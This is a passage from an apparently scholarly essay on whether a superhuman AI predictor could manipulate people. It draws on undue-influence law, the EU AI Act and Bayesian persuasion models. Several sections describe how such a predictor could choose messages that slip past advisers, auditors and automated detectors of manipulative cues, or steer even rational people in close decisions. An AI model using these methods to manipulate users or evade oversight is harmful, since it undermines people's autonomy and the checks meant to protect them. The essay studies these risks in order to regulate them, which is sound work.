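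Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. Jongepier and Klenk doubt that surveys of untrained people can reveal the nature of manipulation, especially if the concept is technical and takes some expertise to grasp. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that an AI might influence its users' views about what counts as manipulation. If those views alone determined what counts, a sufficiently persuasive system could stop being manipulative by convincing everyone that it wasn't.

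### Whether human safeguards would hold

A defender of the parity argument can answer that none of these relationships is unequal enough to test it. Parents and surgeons have only a limited advantage, their targets can consult other adults, and outsiders can check the stronger party's conduct, partly through legal rules. On this view, method markers still identify manipulation between unequal people only because these safeguards make up for the missing parity.

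The safeguards help people discover and stop manipulation, but the concept applies without them. The divorced father could have raised his daughter alone on an island, where she had nobody else to ask and nobody could check on him. If he made her feel guilty whenever she wanted to explore the far side, he would be manipulating her as much as he would in a city. A superhuman predictor could weaken each safeguard to a different extent, making manipulation harder to detect.

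By definition, the predictor's ability isn't limited as a parent's is, but other people could limit how it may use that ability. For example, only three of the 10,000 messages that Irving could send Tonya were much better than the rest at getting her to do X. If the predictor had to choose from ten messages that someone else had picked at random, it would almost never have one of those three to send. Such a rule would restore much of what parity provides, but it would also stop the predictor from finding the explanation that Tonya would understand best.

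Consulting other people works only if the target thinks of doing it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 participants, some of whom talked to an AI agent that was trying to manipulate them. In one comparison, only 13.2% of them noticed signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive. That rose to 28.9% when the agent could also draw on a set of manipulative strategies.

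Noticing an attempt at influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked three stocks with the help of a personalised AI adviser. They detected personalisation more easily when it was based on their circumstances than on their preferred style, and they acknowledged its influence, but it still swayed them more. People who rated their own expertise lower also seemed more susceptible, though this result is exploratory. Every ranking was defensible, so the study can't show whether anyone was wrong to change their mind.

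Even if Ana asks for advice, the predictor may have allowed for it. Suppose that 10,000 misleading messages would persuade her, and that a conversation with her mother would undo the effect of three-quarters of them. A human persuader who found one of these messages by luck would usually fail once she talked to her mother. A predictor that could also forecast the conversation would choose from the 2,500 that would still work. If she consulted three people, each of whom independently caught three-quarters of the messages, about 156 would survive. She would need to consult seven such people to bring the expected number below one, and more in practice, because friends and relatives tend to miss the same things. Another predictor might help her more than any number of relatives, provided that it didn't have the same aims as the first.

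Outside checks are the safeguard most likely to work against a superhuman predictor, but they would need to take a different form. Another surgeon can review a surgeon's advice because she knows as much about the operation as he does, but no human's knowledge matches a superhuman predictor's. Checking its messages for suspicious tactics wouldn't be enough. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in what a language model writes, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface meant to expose such tactics to users. Both methods may work well on current systems, but a superhuman predictor could select messages that get past them, as it could with a careful bystander.

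An auditor could instead examine how the predictor selected its message. A surgeon leaves no full record of the phrasings she considered and why she rejected them, but a predictor's search could. If the record shows that the predictor scored a million messages by how likely each was to make Ana accept and sent her the highest-scoring one, the auditor can know how it chose without understanding Ana better than the predictor does. He does have to be sure that the record is complete and that the predictor did not help write it.

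## How the law treats influence between unequal parties

An auditor with a complete record of a predictor's search could see why it chose its message. Judges rarely have such a record when someone complains that a trusted relative or adviser talked them out of their property. The conversations took place in private, often years earlier, and one of the people may since have died. English judges have dealt with this problem for more than two centuries as undue influence. Most of these cases involve unequal parties, so they help test the claim in premise 3 that method markers fail once an influencer can foresee responses and select messages accordingly.

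### Pressure and ascendancy in English law

The leading modern statement of the rules is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had used undue influence to make her sign. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, repeated a question from an 1807 case about how the intention to sign was produced. If someone produced it by unacceptable means, the court won't let the transaction stand. He thought it impossible to define those means more precisely, because people acquire and use influence in so many ways.

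Some cases involve overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and lawyers call this actual undue influence. In others, one person has gained a dominant influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any specific act of persuasion. For example, a woman who has left all financial decisions to her husband for years may sign whatever he puts in front of her, and a bystander might find nothing wrong with how he got her signature.

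Judges therefore accepted long ago that an innocent-looking method proves little when one person already has a hold over another. That fits premise 3, but for a different reason. These husbands could rely on their wives' trust, even though they couldn't forecast their wives' response to every possible sentence.

Because such influence leaves little evidence, a claimant can shift the burden of proof by showing that she trusted the other person with her affairs (or that he had an ascendancy over her) and that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence. The stronger party then has to produce evidence that he didn't abuse his position. In a nineteenth-century case that Lord Nicholls cites, a father with mortgage debts got his children to pledge property they were due to inherit. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children were still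 partly under their father's control and knew little about business. The father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the court presumes that one party had influence over the other. It does not presume this of marriage, because spouses often make each other large gifts out of affection. Even a child's gift to a parent must be unusual before the burden of proof shifts to the parent. Lord Nicholls said that the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed that every birthday present resulted from undue influence.

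Suppose Ana had let the searching predictor manage her money for years, and then gave most of her savings to the company that runs it. That gift would call for an explanation, while taking a job that suits her would not. A predictor could steer her through 100 close decisions without any of them looking strange enough to shift the burden of proof, although she could still try to prove undue influence directly.

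### Gifts from people who knew what they were doing

Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave her property to its head, Miss Skinner. After leaving, she sued to get some of it back. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was "unusually intelligent", had taken good advice, though not legal advice, and knew exactly what she had done. The trial judge found no undue influence.

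Later that year, the Court of Appeal disagreed with him on this point in *Allcard v. Skinner*, but Miss Allcard still lost because the majority thought she had waited too long to sue. Allen (2022), in *Law and Religion in the Commonwealth*, writes that the few earlier reported cases of religious undue influence concerned exploitative conduct and disgraced former religious officials, while the abuses in her case were less obvious. Lord Justice Lindley found no sign that anyone had put pressure on her beyond what came with the sisterhood's training, vows and rules. He explained that courts set such gifts aside without proof that anyone used their influence, because the circumstances can make proof impossible.

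In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a gift between neighbours. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, came to depend on Susan Osborn for shopping and meals. He offered her his savings several times, and eventually she cashed in his investments and kept £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. The sales also exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, but he had only about £27,000 left in cash. He died a few weeks later, and a cousin sued.

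The trial judge accepted that the gift had been Pritler's own idea and that Osborn hadn't pressed him. The appeal judges set the gift aside anyway. Nobody had told Pritler how large it was or what it would do to his finances, and he had taken no advice. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook's remark that the problem in such cases "is not lack of understanding but lack of independence", though Pritler lacked both.

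Neither case depended on a difference in intelligence. The trial judge thought Pritler still had much of a "formidable intellect" and described Osborn as a woman of no great academic attainment. The parties were unequal because he depended on her. Courts can therefore find undue influence where the influencer is the less able of the two, just as people can recognise manipulation by a five-year-old.

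These cases also count against premise 5, the claim that people who can't judge the method can judge only the outcome. Suppose Pritler had gone through the figures with a solicitor, thought about them for a month, and then made the same gift. He would have been just as poor, but the gift would probably have stood. The House of Lords also confirmed that a claimant doesn't have to show that the transaction was bad for her, although people seldom go to court over a transaction that did them no harm.

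A defender of the parity argument could reply that judges have to decide for one side even if a question has no answer, and that a rule about the burden of proof lets them do so. Judges also disagree about what the presumption means. Lord Nicholls treats it as a way of inferring that someone abused his influence. One of the judges in Miss Allcard's case said that the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient did anything wrong. The judges in Pritler's case followed him. On that view, a court can protect the weaker party without deciding whether anyone misused their influence. But Lindley justified the rule by saying that such misuse is hard to prove, which assumes that there is a fact to prove.

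### Excessive strength in American law

American courts often define undue influence using section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law by legal scholars. Under this definition, undue influence is unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relation to him justifies her in assuming that he won't act against her welfare. According to LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller*, a case summary, one court adopted the definition in the case of a woman with a known history of psychiatric illness who sold her land for far too little. The people who persuaded her were secretly working for the buyers, and she had no independent advice. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, explains that the persuader in such cases is at fault for improperly using trust or power to put his own objective in place of the other person's will, not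 for misrepresentation.

*Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1966, is closer to the case of a superhuman predictor. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. By his account, he had been awake for 40 hours when the district superintendent and his school principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the case unless he resigned at once. He signed. A month later a court dismissed the charges, but the district refused to take him back.

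The appeal court found no duress, because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings, and no adequate claim of fraud. But it held that his account, if true, could amount to undue influence, which it described as persuasion that overcomes the will without convincing the judgment. It thought undue influence could result from weakness on one side, strength on the other, or both. In its view, using extraordinary force on someone of normal abilities is as unfair a match as using ordinary force on someone unusually weak.

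The court admitted that judges had rarely considered cases of excessive strength. A superhuman predictor talking to a healthy adult like Ana would be such a case if its messages exert the wrong sort of force. The fact about her work doesn't exert that force, because it convinces her judgment. The sentence about Clara is harder to classify, because it made Ana forget her sick father by distracting her, without pressuring her.

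To tell when persuasion has become excessive, the court listed seven warning signs, several of which usually occur together:

- an unusual or inappropriate time
- an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no advisers on the weaker side
- claims that there is no time to consult any

These are method markers, and they have the weakness described in premise 3. The court imagined the superintendent calling Odorizzi into his office a day or two later, explaining the options, and letting him consult a lawyer and think overnight. It thought that nobody could then have complained of excessive pressure, and that Odorizzi would not have resigned. A searching predictor could look for words that would make him resign even under those conditions. The warning signs would be absent, but the court could still ask whether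 the words had convinced his judgment or only overcome his will.

Outside special relationships, American law leaves people a lot of room to persuade each other. In *Neither Persuasion Nor Pressure Of Circumstances Is Duress*, a section of his treatise on contracts, Williston says that argument, entreaty and advice don't make a transaction voidable unless they coerce the other person's will. The California court likewise had no sympathy for a shopper who buys a dress because of a saleswoman's wiles and regrets it when her best friend sees it.

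The rules are stricter for a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or trustee who has undertaken to act in another person's interests. *Relationship Giving Dominance To One Party*, another section of the treatise, says that a lawyer who asks a court to enforce a contract with his client must be ready to show that it is fair to her. The same rule covers doctors, pastors and anyone else in a position to exert undue influence over another person. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court, the trial court found undue influence because a lawyer had gained an advantage from a contract he made with his clients while representing them.

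A court that applies this rule doesn't have to reconstruct how the lawyer persuaded his client. If the company that ran Ana's predictor owed her such a duty as her careers adviser, it could not secretly take a commission from her new employer, even if it gave her good reasons to move. But the duty comes from the role, not from superior ability, so a company that openly used the predictor to recruit for the employer might not owe it to her.

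### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the usual test of what an advertiser or shop does is its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If the trader could foresee that a practice would distort the choices only of an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is its likely effect on the average member of that group.

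The directive has its own definition of undue influence, which is exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The trader doesn't have to use or threaten force, but inequality alone isn't enough, and neither is a clever message that applies no pressure.

A dispute about an Italian lender, Compass Banca, raised the question of how rational the average consumer is. The lender offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and customers signed both contracts with no waiting period in between. The Italian consumer authority worried that customers would wrongly think the loan and the insurance were linked. It asked the lender to leave seven days between the two signings, and when the lender didn't comply, the authority classed the practice as aggressive.

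The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in November 2024. According to IPPT's summary of the ruling, *CJEU*, national courts may take cognitive biases into account when considering how an average consumer would behave. But the risk of a bias alone doesn't show that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Selling the loan and the insurance together isn't always aggressive, and doesn't in itself put pressure on customers, even if it is likely to bias them.

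Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, is partly critical of the ruling but thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling a cautious update and report growing criticism that the model of a rational, informed consumer overlooks the power imbalances built into digital services.

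Personalised messages create a different difficulty, since the sentence about Clara might sway Ana and nobody else in Europe. If a predictor sent 10,000 people a different sentence each, it could change all their decisions without sending anything that would affect an average consumer. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, when a practice is highly personalised, the standard can be the perspective of the single person it targeted. The test then depends on what the message did to that person, as it does on a target-centred account.

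### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 deals directly with manipulation by machines. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that meet several conditions together, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 discuss each one.

The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Its aim or effect must be to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

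The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by method, such as whether the system is open about its aims and gives accurate information. But the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice and still can't control or resist, so being open about its search would not by itself exempt a searching predictor from the ban. The ban can apply even if the company that runs the predictor intends no harm.

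The fact about Ana's work falls outside the ban, because it doesn't impair her ability to decide. The sentence about Clara might fall within it, because it crowds out what matters most to Ana, and she takes a job she would otherwise have refused. One could dispute whether a true sentence counts as a manipulative technique, and whether losing a year with her sick father counts as significant harm.

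The harm condition makes the ban depend on both method and outcome. Honest advice that turns out badly is legal under this article, and so is a manipulative message that is unlikely to hurt anyone. If Ana's father were about to recover and the job were ideal for her, the predictor could use Clara in the same way, with the same effect on Ana's reasoning, without breaking this rule. That wouldn't show that Ana wasn't manipulated, since legislators often ban only the harmful instances of something.

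Courts and regulators will also have to decide what to compare Ana's decision with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses measuring harm by whether a person would have been better off if the system had not acted. It warns against using the person's earlier state as the baseline, because people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. Some researchers instead try to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without the system. For Ana, the result could depend on whether the alternative to the message about Clara is no message or a message about her father.

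Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't mention subliminal or deceptive techniques. The list of causes keeps the rule from treating every predictable response as a vulnerability. It also means that Ana, a healthy adult with a good job, probably has no protection under the rule, however easily a predictor could exploit her old rivalry.

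Both bans have applied since February 2025, earlier than most of the Act's other duties. The maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Sunstein would go further than a ban on selected practices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes a right against manipulation and works out what it would mean for artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", which is deliberately making an option harder to choose than it needs to be. Sludge is easier to regulate than some of the others, because an inspector can count how many pages a customer must click through to cancel a subscription without knowing anything about the customer's mind. She could not test the message about Clara that way. A general right would cover such a message only if courts could decide whether it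 respected Ana's capacity for reflective choice, as Sunstein's definition requires.

### What each rule looks at

The table sorts these rules by what a court or regulator has to examine.

| Rule | Stronger party's position | Method | Target's capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence (England) | Not essential | Improper pressure | Whether her will was free | Disadvantage not essential |
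| Presumed undue influence (England) | Trust or ascendancy | No proof of a specific act needed | Whether she decided independently | A transaction that calls for explanation |
| Unfair persuasion (Restatement, section 177) | Domination or a relation of trust | Unfair persuasion | Weakness as evidence | An unfair bargain as evidence |
| Excessive pressure (California) | Dominance, with or without a relation of trust | Seven warning signs | Susceptibility to pressure | A bad bargain is not enough |
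| Fiduciary duty | Central | Of little importance | Of little importance | Advantage to the fiduciary, fairness of the bargain |
| Undue influence in EU consumer law | Position of power | Pressure | Average or vulnerable consumer | A distorted decision |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not essential | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Impaired ability to decide | Significant harm, actual or likely |
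| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not essential | Exploiting a vulnerability | Age, disability or situation | Significant harm, actual or likely |
| Sunstein's proposed right | Not essential | Manipulation | Capacity for reflective choice | Depends on how legislators write it |

None of these rules requires the parties to be roughly equal, and several apply only when they aren't. A searching predictor can most easily get around the rules that rely most on visible features of the method, such as California's warning signs. Presumed undue influence and fiduciary duty are harder to evade because they depend on the stronger party's position, which the predictor can't change by choosing better words.

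So the law offers some support for premise 3 and very little for premise 5. When judges can't rely on the method, they ask who depended on whom, who gained, and whether the weaker party had a real chance to decide independently. However, these are tests for undoing contracts or fining companies, and they don't have to match the meaning of "manipulation", since a lawyer can break his duty to a client without manipulating her.

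### Advice from someone less capable than the influencer

A stronger party most often rebuts the English presumption by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. In the wives' cases, the House of Lords said that a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents in plain language, tell her how much she might owe and that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers. The wives' lawyers had complained that such advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade.

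The solicitor has to be independent and to understand what the wife is about to sign. He doesn't have to be more persuasive than her husband. He doesn't have to approve of the transaction either, since a competent adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons. An ordinary lawyer could do the same for Ana. He wouldn't need to know how the predictor had chosen its messages to tell her that the contract abroad ties her down for five years. If the contract were too complicated for him but not for the predictor, he would need help from another system or would have to advise her not to sign.

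Lord Nicholls pointed out, though, that someone can understand exactly what she is doing and still be acting under another person's influence. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a report of a later case, says that a solicitor's involvement isn't always enough, and that the court must be satisfied that the advice actually freed the giver's will. A human adviser might never be able to show that his advice had done this if a predictor had chosen messages whose influence would survive it.

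The burden of proof would then fall on the company that ran the predictor, and the company would lose. That protects targets, but it might also lead companies to refuse to deal with any of them. Suppose 1,000 people make large investments with companies whose predictors they trust, and the predictors misuse their influence in 50 of these cases. If no advice can rebut the presumption, all 1,000 people could undo their investments, including the 950 whom nobody wronged. The House of Lords had a similar concern that banks would stop lending against family homes if wives could too easily escape their guarantees.

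The law sets out steps that banks can follow without investigating anyone's marriage. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) made it simpler to tell when banks must take them. A couple had borrowed £384,000 together, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The lower courts had looked at the loan as a whole and decided that the bank didn't need to take the steps. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a bank must take them whenever more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan visibly goes to pay one partner's own debts.

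A similar rule for AI advisers could apply whenever the company behind the adviser stands to gain from the user's decision, so nobody would have to measure how much more capable the adviser was than the user. The rule would settle when to take precautions, but it wouldn't make them effective against an adviser that had taken them into account in its predictions.

Undoing a transaction afterwards doesn't require an adviser, but it also has limits. Miss Allcard lost her case because she sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood, and a predictor might keep its target content for longer than that. A court can also return money or shares more easily than it can return the year Ana would have spent with her father.

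Removing the influencer's reason to steer its target may be more reliable. If the law bars the company from profiting when Ana goes abroad, the company has less reason to make its predictor search for whatever will get her to go. Judges can enforce that rule by tracing payments, without understanding either mind. The rule would not stop a predictor that steered her abroad for some reason other than money.

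## Steering a fully rational person by choosing what she learns

Courts that ask whether the weaker party decided independently assume that someone who knows the facts and thinks for herself is fairly safe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers the extreme case of a person who never makes a mistake in reasoning and knows both how someone else selected her information and that he did it to serve himself. He can still change what she does, often by a great deal, but her starting beliefs limit how often he succeeds.

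That limit matters for premise 4 of the parity argument, because the premise does not specify how much an influencer could achieve by predicting responses and choosing messages.

### A prosecutor and a judge who makes no mistakes

In the model, a sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way. Both start with the same belief about the facts, called the prior. The sender chooses a signal, which is a procedure for producing evidence, with known error rates, like a medical test. The receiver sees which procedure he chose, and he commits to reporting the result honestly, whatever it is. She then updates her prior on the result using Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence. Her new belief is called the posterior.

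In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call and what to ask them.

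If he investigates nothing, the judge stays at 30% and acquits everyone. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the 30 guilty people in every 100. But he can do better than that. His best investigation always says "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and also says it for 3/7 of the innocent. In every 100 cases, that makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. When the judge hears "guilty", she knows that it is exactly 50% likely to be true, and she convicts. (The model assumes that she does what the sender prefers when she is indifferent.)

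| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Nobody has fooled the judge, who knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. She is right 70% of the time, as she would have been without any evidence. But out of every 100 defendants, she now sends 30 innocent people to prison, whereas without evidence she would have let 30 guilty people go. Since she thinks these errors are equally bad, she is no worse off by her own standards.

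The prosecutor can't get more convictions by saying "guilty" every time. Dughmi and Xu point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) that a judge who knew of such a policy would attach no meaning to the word and would acquit everyone. More generally, a rational person's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must average to her prior. If the judge knew that she would be at least 40% confident of guilt whatever the investigation found, she should be at least 40% confident already. In the example, she ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction rationality imposes, so with suitable evidence a sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior.

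The averaging rule sets a ceiling. Suppose the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least t, and she convicts in a share C of all cases. Those cases alone contribute at least C × t to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. So

C × t ≤ prior, which means C ≤ prior / t

With this judge's prior of 30% and threshold of 50%, C can be at most 60%, however capable the sender is.

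The ceiling protects people much better when they find a claim unlikely than when they are already close to acting on it. If someone thinks a claim is 1% likely and would act on it at 50%, a sender can get her to act at most 2% of the time. If she already thinks it 48% likely, he can get her to act up to 96% of the time. So a predictor would find it very hard to talk a fully rational Ana into something absurd, but could get the choice it wanted in nearly all of 100 close decisions.

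### What it is worth to know the judge

The prosecutor has so far known exactly when the judge will convict. To see what this knowledge is worth, suppose that half of all judges convict at 50% and the other half only at 75%. (A judge would convict at 75% if she thought that convicting an innocent person was three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.)

A prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart has to use the same investigation for all of them. If he aims to make them 50% sure of guilt, he succeeds in 60% of cases, but only the lenient half of the judges convict, so he gets convictions in 30% of cases. If he aims for 75%, his investigation can return a guilty result for only 1/7 of the innocent. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 10 innocent people then get that result, and both kinds of judge convict them, so he gets convictions in 40% of cases.

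No combination of the two does better. If the judge's belief in guilt is 50%, he has a one in two chance of conviction, and at 75% he is certain of it. His chance is therefore never more than 4/3 of that belief. Because the belief averages 30%, his chance can't average more than 40%.

A prosecutor who can tell the judges apart wins convictions in 60% of cases before lenient judges and 40% before strict ones, or 50% overall. These are the highest rates possible with each kind of judge, so even a perfect mind reader couldn't get more than 50% overall.

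Predicting the target therefore gains the prosecutor ten percentage points here and leaves the lenient judges worse off. When he can't recognise them, he has to give them evidence strong enough for a strict judge, and they are right 90% of the time. When he can, he gives them weaker evidence, and they are right only 70% of the time. In either case, the strict judges are no better off than they would be without any evidence.

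He can't get the same benefit by asking the judge how strict she is, because a lenient judge would get better evidence by pretending to be strict. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, reports a more general result by Kolotilin and co-authors, who found that a sender gains nothing from questioning receivers about their private preferences. An influencer who can predict those preferences has an advantage he couldn't get by asking.

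The other two parts of cognitive parity, knowledge of the facts and the ability to search, also help the sender reach the ceiling. Suppose the best available tests can only sort 100 defendants into 40 who are each 60% likely to be guilty and 60 who are each 10% likely. The prosecutor can add ten people from the weaker group to the 40 before the lenient judge's belief falls to 50%. He gets 50 convictions, compared with 60 if he could find out exactly who is guilty. The ability to search matters because, as Dughmi and Xu show, even computing how well the best signal would do can be intractable when the receiver has many options whose payoffs vary independently.

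For premise 4, this means that an influencer can steer someone by foreseeing her responses and choosing what she learns, even if she has no biases or weaknesses to exploit. It also means that greater ability brings him closer to the limit on his influence but doesn't raise it. Armstrong's AI that can convince anyone of anything in an hour could not exist if its listeners were fully rational and knew its policy. A rational Ana who knew the searching predictor's policy would discount any reason it gave her. To regain her trust, it would have to refrain from recommending some unsuitable jobs.

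### A sender who can change the report

Most influencers haven't bound themselves to report honestly. If the prosecutor can say whatever he likes after learning the truth, and the judge has no way to check, he will always say "guilty" and she will always acquit. Economists call this cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as he would under any other way of communicating, including cheap talk.

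Kamenica also describes models in which the sender can sometimes secretly change the result. Suppose our prosecutor can do so in a known share of cases, and always writes "guilty" when he can. If that share is at most 3/7 (about 43%), he can still get 60% convictions by choosing a more accurate investigation to make up for the forgeries. If the share is higher, even a perfect investigation can't make "guilty" credible enough, and he gets no convictions. Lipnowski and co-authors found that such models generally have a level of credibility at which the sender's success changes abruptly.

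So a sender can gain from rules that stop him from lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that the sender can still gain if he is allowed to withhold results, as long as he can't falsify them and the receiver knows which tests he ran. A judge who knows the prosecutor ordered a DNA test but hears nothing about the result will assume it was bad for the prosecutor. The company behind a predictor could similarly have a selfish reason to let auditors inspect its procedure, because users would then have more reason to follow the predictor's advice.

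### Receivers who start from the wrong belief or reason badly

The sender and the receiver may also start from different beliefs. If the judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty but only 10% are, the same investigation gets convictions in about 49% of cases, and nearly four-fifths of those she convicts are innocent. If 50% are guilty, it gets convictions in about 71% of cases. According to Kamenica, Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* finds that if the receiver's action depends only on her average estimate of some quantity, a sender usually gains from being able to produce evidence, even when her mistake already favours him.

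Errors in reasoning can raise the ceiling or lower it. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) sets out a model in which the receiver gives the prior too much or too little weight, and the sender knows exactly how she does so. One common version is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A rational judge has α = β = 1. If α is 0.5 and β is still 1, she partly neglects how rare guilt is and treats prior odds of 3 to 7 as roughly 2 to 3. The prosecutor's investigation can then return a guilty result for about 65% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, and he gets convictions in 76% of cases. If she neglected the prior completely (α = 0), he could get convictions in nearly 100% of cases. If she gave it too much weight, with α = 2, he could get them in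 only about 43%.

The judge who partly neglects the prior is right only 54% of the time, much less often than if she had heard no evidence. Hearing evidence can't make a rational judge who knows the true odds do worse on average, because she could always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its receivers, limited rationality may be part of the reason.

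No such ceiling applies if the receiver treats repeated evidence as independent, an error known as correlation neglect. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Levy and colleagues showed in 2022 that a sender can produce essentially any belief in such a receiver by sending many suitably correlated signals. Suppose an investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for ten out of 11 innocent ones. That result is almost worthless as evidence, since it is only 1.1 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. But if nine witnesses repeat it and the judge thinks each found it out separately, she multiplies her odds of guilt by 1.1 nine times and ends up just above 50%. The prosecutor then gets convictions in about 94% of cases, and he can approach 100% with weaker evidence and more witnesses. None of the witnesses has to lie about the result, but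 they must let the judge think they are independent.

Another kind of error concerns causes. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who wants people to believe that two things are correlated only because something else causes both, when in fact one causes the other. A tobacco company might claim that some hidden trait makes people both smoke and develop cancer. A sophisticated receiver knows that the sender can never prove this, so he can't persuade her. But he may get a naive receiver to give up her true belief if he can find a mistake elsewhere in her beliefs about causes.

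Random errors have a different effect. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, studied receivers who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one. They found that if the sender cares only about the receiver's choice, his best signal reveals less to a more rational receiver. Suppose the judge convicts 88% of the time when guilt is 70% likely and 12% of the time when it is 30% likely, with the same kind of noise at other levels. The prosecutor then does best to bring her to about 68% rather than just 50%, where she would convict only half the time. He gets convictions in only about 38% of cases, and he would have got a good part of those without any evidence.

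The persuader can do reasonably well without knowing how noisy the target's choices are. According to Feng and colleagues, a suitable signal designed for a fully rational target gets him at least half of what he could get if he knew. But if his payoff depends on the facts as well as on her choice, for instance because he would rather convict the guilty, no signal guarantees him any fixed share of that amount.

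A judge who is exactly undecided at 50% might acquit, which would leave the original prosecutor with no convictions. He can protect himself by making the evidence slightly stronger. If the signal "guilty" raises her belief in guilt to 51%, he still gets convictions in about 59% of cases. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) identifies a general condition under which the sender loses very little by taking such precautions, even if the receiver picks whichever of her nearly best options is worst for him.

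A sender can sometimes get his way every time by telling the whole truth. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) defines full persuasion as getting the receiver to take the sender's preferred action whatever the facts are, and examines when this is possible with people who care about risk itself. Suppose Ana would accept the same job in either Oslo or Madrid, but can't bear not knowing which it will be, so she plans to stay at home. A predictor that tells her where the job is will get her to go in either case. Her beliefs still average to her prior, but the ceiling doesn't apply because it assumed that she goes only if one particular thing is likely enough.

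The model also assumes that the receiver can list the possible states of the world in advance. In *bayesian persuasion* on LessWrong, an economist raised the model because of worries about persuasive AI. One doubt in the discussion is whether anyone could define the set of possible states in most real cases. A judge can divide the possibilities into guilt and innocence, but someone deciding what to do with her life may never have thought of a consideration before a predictor mentions it. She then has no prior that her possible new beliefs must average to.

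### A sender who can simulate the receiver

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) gives the sender something closer to a predictor's ability. Before he chooses how to inform the receiver, he can use a simulation of her to learn how she would respond to a particular message under a particular policy. The simulation represents customer surveys, experiments on users or a machine learning model. Receivers differ in how sceptical they are, and the sender can query the simulation only a limited number of times.

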